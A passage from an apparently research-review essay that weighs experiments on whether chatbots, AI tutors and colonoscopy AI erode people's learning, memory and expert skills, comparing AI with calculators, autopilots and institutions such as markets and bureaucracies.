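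GPT Base raised practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the comparison group. If students without AI averaged 30 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group about 68 and 30. Even with the better design, the large improvement disappeared when students no longer had the tool.

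Three newer experiments gave conflicting results on whether ordinary chatbots harm learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had American adults solve fraction problems. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to learn Trio, a software library none of them had used. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it.

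| Experiment | People | Time with AI | Unaided result compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 | Part of a 15-minute session | 71% of problems correct, against 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Up to 35 minutes | About 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Up to 35 minutes | 7.2 percentage points higher at once, 3.9 points higher a week later |

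Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap in their first experiment, 57% against 74%. But they had excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had AI, so its smaller gap is more believable.

The programmers who used AI scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on the quiz. They didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The undergraduates gained 0.28 standard deviations on the immediate test and 0.21 a week later.

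The results may differ partly because participants had different reasons for doing the tasks. The undergraduates earned more if they did well on the tests. The adults solving fractions got the same pay however many they solved, and could type "answer?" to see a solution. The programmers also got a flat fee, and were told to finish as fast as they could. People may learn less from a chatbot when they are trying to finish a task than when they are trying to learn.

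The time students spend working also matters. Both groups of undergraduates spent about as long on the task, though those with AI spent slightly less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student whose essay is finished in ten minutes can stop working. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with an online tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Fan adds that their unsupervised scores rose. Other things changed over those years, but we'd expect this pattern if students were copying answers.

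### Are people who ask for hints just better students?

In all three newer experiments, people who asked for explanations did better than those who asked for answers. The undergraduates who had AI write for them handed in better essays at first, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than those of students who had never had it. The four programmers who left all the coding to AI were the fastest, but scored 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts scored 65%.

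This fits the prediction from satellite navigation, but the researchers didn't choose who asked for what. The results from Liu and colleagues show why that matters:

| What people did | Number | Problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI and mainly got answers | 189 | 65% |
| Had AI and got hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% |
| Had no access to AI | 277 | 77% |
| Had AI and reported not using it | 37 | 89% |

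The people who had AI and ignored it did much better than those who never had it. Ignoring AI wouldn't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems and probably couldn't reveal such differences. These differences may also explain some of the 11-point gap between people who used AI for answers and those who used it for hints.

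A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The gap may exist because weaker players were more likely to ask for help.

The comparison of GPT Base with GPT Tutor doesn't have this weakness, because Bastani and colleagues assigned students to each chatbot. It remains the best evidence that a chatbot that gives hints does less damage than one that gives answers.

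### Systems that tell and systems that ask

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, followed 67 people for a month as they learned to spot fake news. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average while they used it. But on the new items they judged alone, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first.

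An MIT article by Conner-Simons, *Your brain on AI*, says that participants had become 15% worse at identifying fake news without AI than they were before. That claim is too strong, because lost skill should also have shown up at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared, and accuracy there fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. People may instead have been tired after the discussions, or still relying on the chatbot after it was removed. The experiment had no comparison group that never used AI, so it can't show which explanation is right.

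The finding about telling and asking is weaker still. Everyone used the same chatbot, and a language model sorted the conversations by the methods the chatbot used. People who got more guiding questions were slightly less accurate during the conversation but more accurate afterwards, with a correlation of 0.29 between questions and later accuracy (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But guiding questions correlated even more strongly with accuracy before the conversation (0.46). Rani and colleagues suggest that the questions taught people something they kept from one session to the next. It could equally be that the chatbot asked skilled people more questions, because it was built to argue with people who were wrong and agree with people who were right.

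Experiments that assign people to different styles of help are more convincing. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes an earlier one by Danry and colleagues, in which people spotted faulty logic better when the AI gave feedback as questions than as explanations. But the experiment only tested people while they had AI help, not what they could do later without it.

Asking students questions can also fail to help them. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which 329 students got different kinds of AI feedback on their work. The odds that a student revised the work were about three times as high after direct advice as after prompts to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. Beginners often didn't know what to do with a question. Revising isn't the same as learning, but a student who gives up on a chatbot's questions won't learn much from them.

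### Memory and brain activity

The most famous study of AI and thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in 2025. They had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Activity in different parts of the brain was least coordinated in the ChatGPT users, who also felt less ownership of their essays and had more trouble remembering what they had written.

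In a final session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and still seemed less engaged, which Kosmyna and colleagues called "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that session. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the group they differed from most had already done so three times, so lack of practice could explain some of the difference.

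Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise further problems in a published comment, including the team's analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results, and too little detail for others to reproduce them. Even if the recordings are sound, weaker connectivity during a task isn't damage. A person using a calculator probably also thinks less hard than one doing long division.

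The memory result is more useful, and it fits the research on saved files. People had little reason to remember sentences they hadn't composed and could produce again. Fan cites a longer experiment in which 120 people studied either with a chatbot or in the traditional way, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Researchers could test the prediction about trust by telling half of the participants that they would lose the chatbot before the test, and seeing whether that half remembered more.

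### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after.

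The study compared two periods without assigning anyone to use AI, so differences in patients or season may have affected the result. Many people nonetheless took it as proof that AI makes doctors worse.

A newer trial in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Given the published margin of error, the data are consistent with a true rate after AI of about 23% to 31%. A fall as large as the one in Poland is therefore unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

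The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, it was no better than at the start, so the doctors hadn't lost skill or learned anything lasting from the software.

The two studies measured different growths, so they may not conflict as much as they seem to. The Polish doctors also worked in clinics that still used AI routinely, while the Norwegian doctors went without it for the whole last phase. Although neither study tested this, doctors who have AI for some patients may pay less attention when it is off, and recover once it is permanently removed.

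Other evidence on whether experts are safer is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, which fits the calculator prediction. They also cite another in which adults with less education kept some of their gains. The programmers who learned Trio lost a good deal. Most were experienced, but they were beginners with that library, so years in a job are a poor guide to what AI will do to a particular skill.

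*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice looked more reliant on AI tended to improve more slowly, except for people who had reached elite competitions. These competitions ban AI, so people who had let it replace their practice probably didn't qualify. Those who did qualify may also know how to use AI without losing skill.

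### Where the older tools mislead

A calculator takes over one narrow step and leaves the rest to the student, so schools could stop drilling long division and spend more time on choosing the right calculation. Fan argues that education has usually adapted to technology by moving up to work that machines couldn't do. With AI, students hand over the higher-level steps as well. In 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the most common kinds of work were creating something new (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). These figures suggest that schools can't simply repeat what they did with calculators, although they don't show how much thinking the students did themselves.

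Calculators are also almost never wrong, so users rarely need arithmetic to check them. Chatbots make mistakes that are harder to spot. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the experiment on programmers, says people will still need coding skills to catch errors and oversee AI. The programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding faults in code, probably because they had run into fewer errors of their own to fix.

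More reliable models would leave people fewer mistakes to catch. But if the research on saved files is a good guide, people will remember less as they trust the model more. The experiments above mostly used GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-5 in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from AI agents that write code without anyone having to compose a question, because composing questions made some of their participants think.

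The biggest difference between chatbots and earlier tools such as calculators and autopilots is that chatbots can teach, for example by explaining why a student's method failed. In one trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised comforting someone while AI gave them feedback on their attempts, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. In another, which Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* summarises, human tutors checked the replies of Google's tutoring model to 165 students and approved 76.4% of them with little or no editing.

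Results from ordinary schools are more modest. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set up to coach instead of giving answers. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This is similar to the gain from practising on Khan Academy alone, so the tutor may have added little.

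Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including two of the researchers behind GPT Tutor, tried to improve on a tutor that only responds to questions. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, they describe a five-month programming course for 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, but for half of them an algorithm chose each practice problem to suit the student, while the rest got problems in a fixed order. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. Because both groups had the chatbot, this result shows the value of well-chosen problems, not of the chatbot. The students had volunteered for the course, and according to The Hechinger Report, those who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed order.

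When people use a chatbot as a teacher, a human tutor may be a better guide to its effects than a calculator. When they use it to get answers, the closest comparison may be the answer key at the back of a textbook. The same student can do both in one evening, so a forecast has to include how often people will choose each use.

### Print, markets and bureaucracies

All of these tools help one person with one task. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that AI belongs with much larger systems, such as print, markets and bureaucracies. Print gave people access to what others had written, while markets and bureaucracies compress what millions of people know into something simple enough to act on. For example, a buyer can respond to a rise in the price of copper without knowing that a strike at a mine caused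 it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants, which the model learned from.

Such summaries always leave something out. Before 2008, central banks managed the economy by watching a few numbers and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. Farrell and colleagues expect language models to have a similar weakness, working best in common situations and worst in rare ones. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that there may be no sign when a model has reached an unusual case. If people hand more of their thinking to AI, those with unusual problems, such as patients with rare diseases, may therefore get worse help than the average user. Comparing AI to a calculator wouldn't lead us to predict this.

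The comparison also raises the question of whether AI will make people think alike. Farrell and colleagues point out that people had the same argument about earlier systems. The sociologist Max Weber feared bureaucracy would make life uniform, while Mill thought trade would introduce people to other ways of living. So far there is little evidence either way. Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students with AI were no more alike than essays by students without it, but they studied only one assignment, and the result could be different if a whole generation of students used the same few models.

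Farrell and colleagues insist that large models aren't intelligent agents. That claim has become harder to defend as companies sell models that carry out long tasks by themselves, which may be better compared to human assistants. But their account of how a model draws on other people's work doesn't depend on whether models are agents.

They combine several comparisons themselves, likening AI to print in one respect and to markets in another. Forecasters can do the same with the smaller tools by using each for the step it resembles. If a medical student uses a chatbot for diagnosis, a forecaster could draw on calculators to ask whether she learned to diagnose first, on autopilots to ask whether she still follows the reasoning, and on bureaucracies to ask what happens to patients who don't fit the usual pattern. Researchers could then measure each step separately and add up the effects, as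 in the earlier formula for mediators.

Past technologies will sometimes support different predictions. Experience with calculators suggests that students can safely hand over a skill once they have mastered it, but the pilots had mastered all the skills they were tested on and still lost some of them. The difference may be that the pilots' weak points were decisions that change from flight to flight, while arithmetic facts such as 7 × 8 = 56 stay the same. If so, we should expect a doctor who relies on AI to keep her knowledge of standard drug doses longer than her ability to diagnose confusing cases. A hospital could check this by testing its doctors on both every year, without AI.
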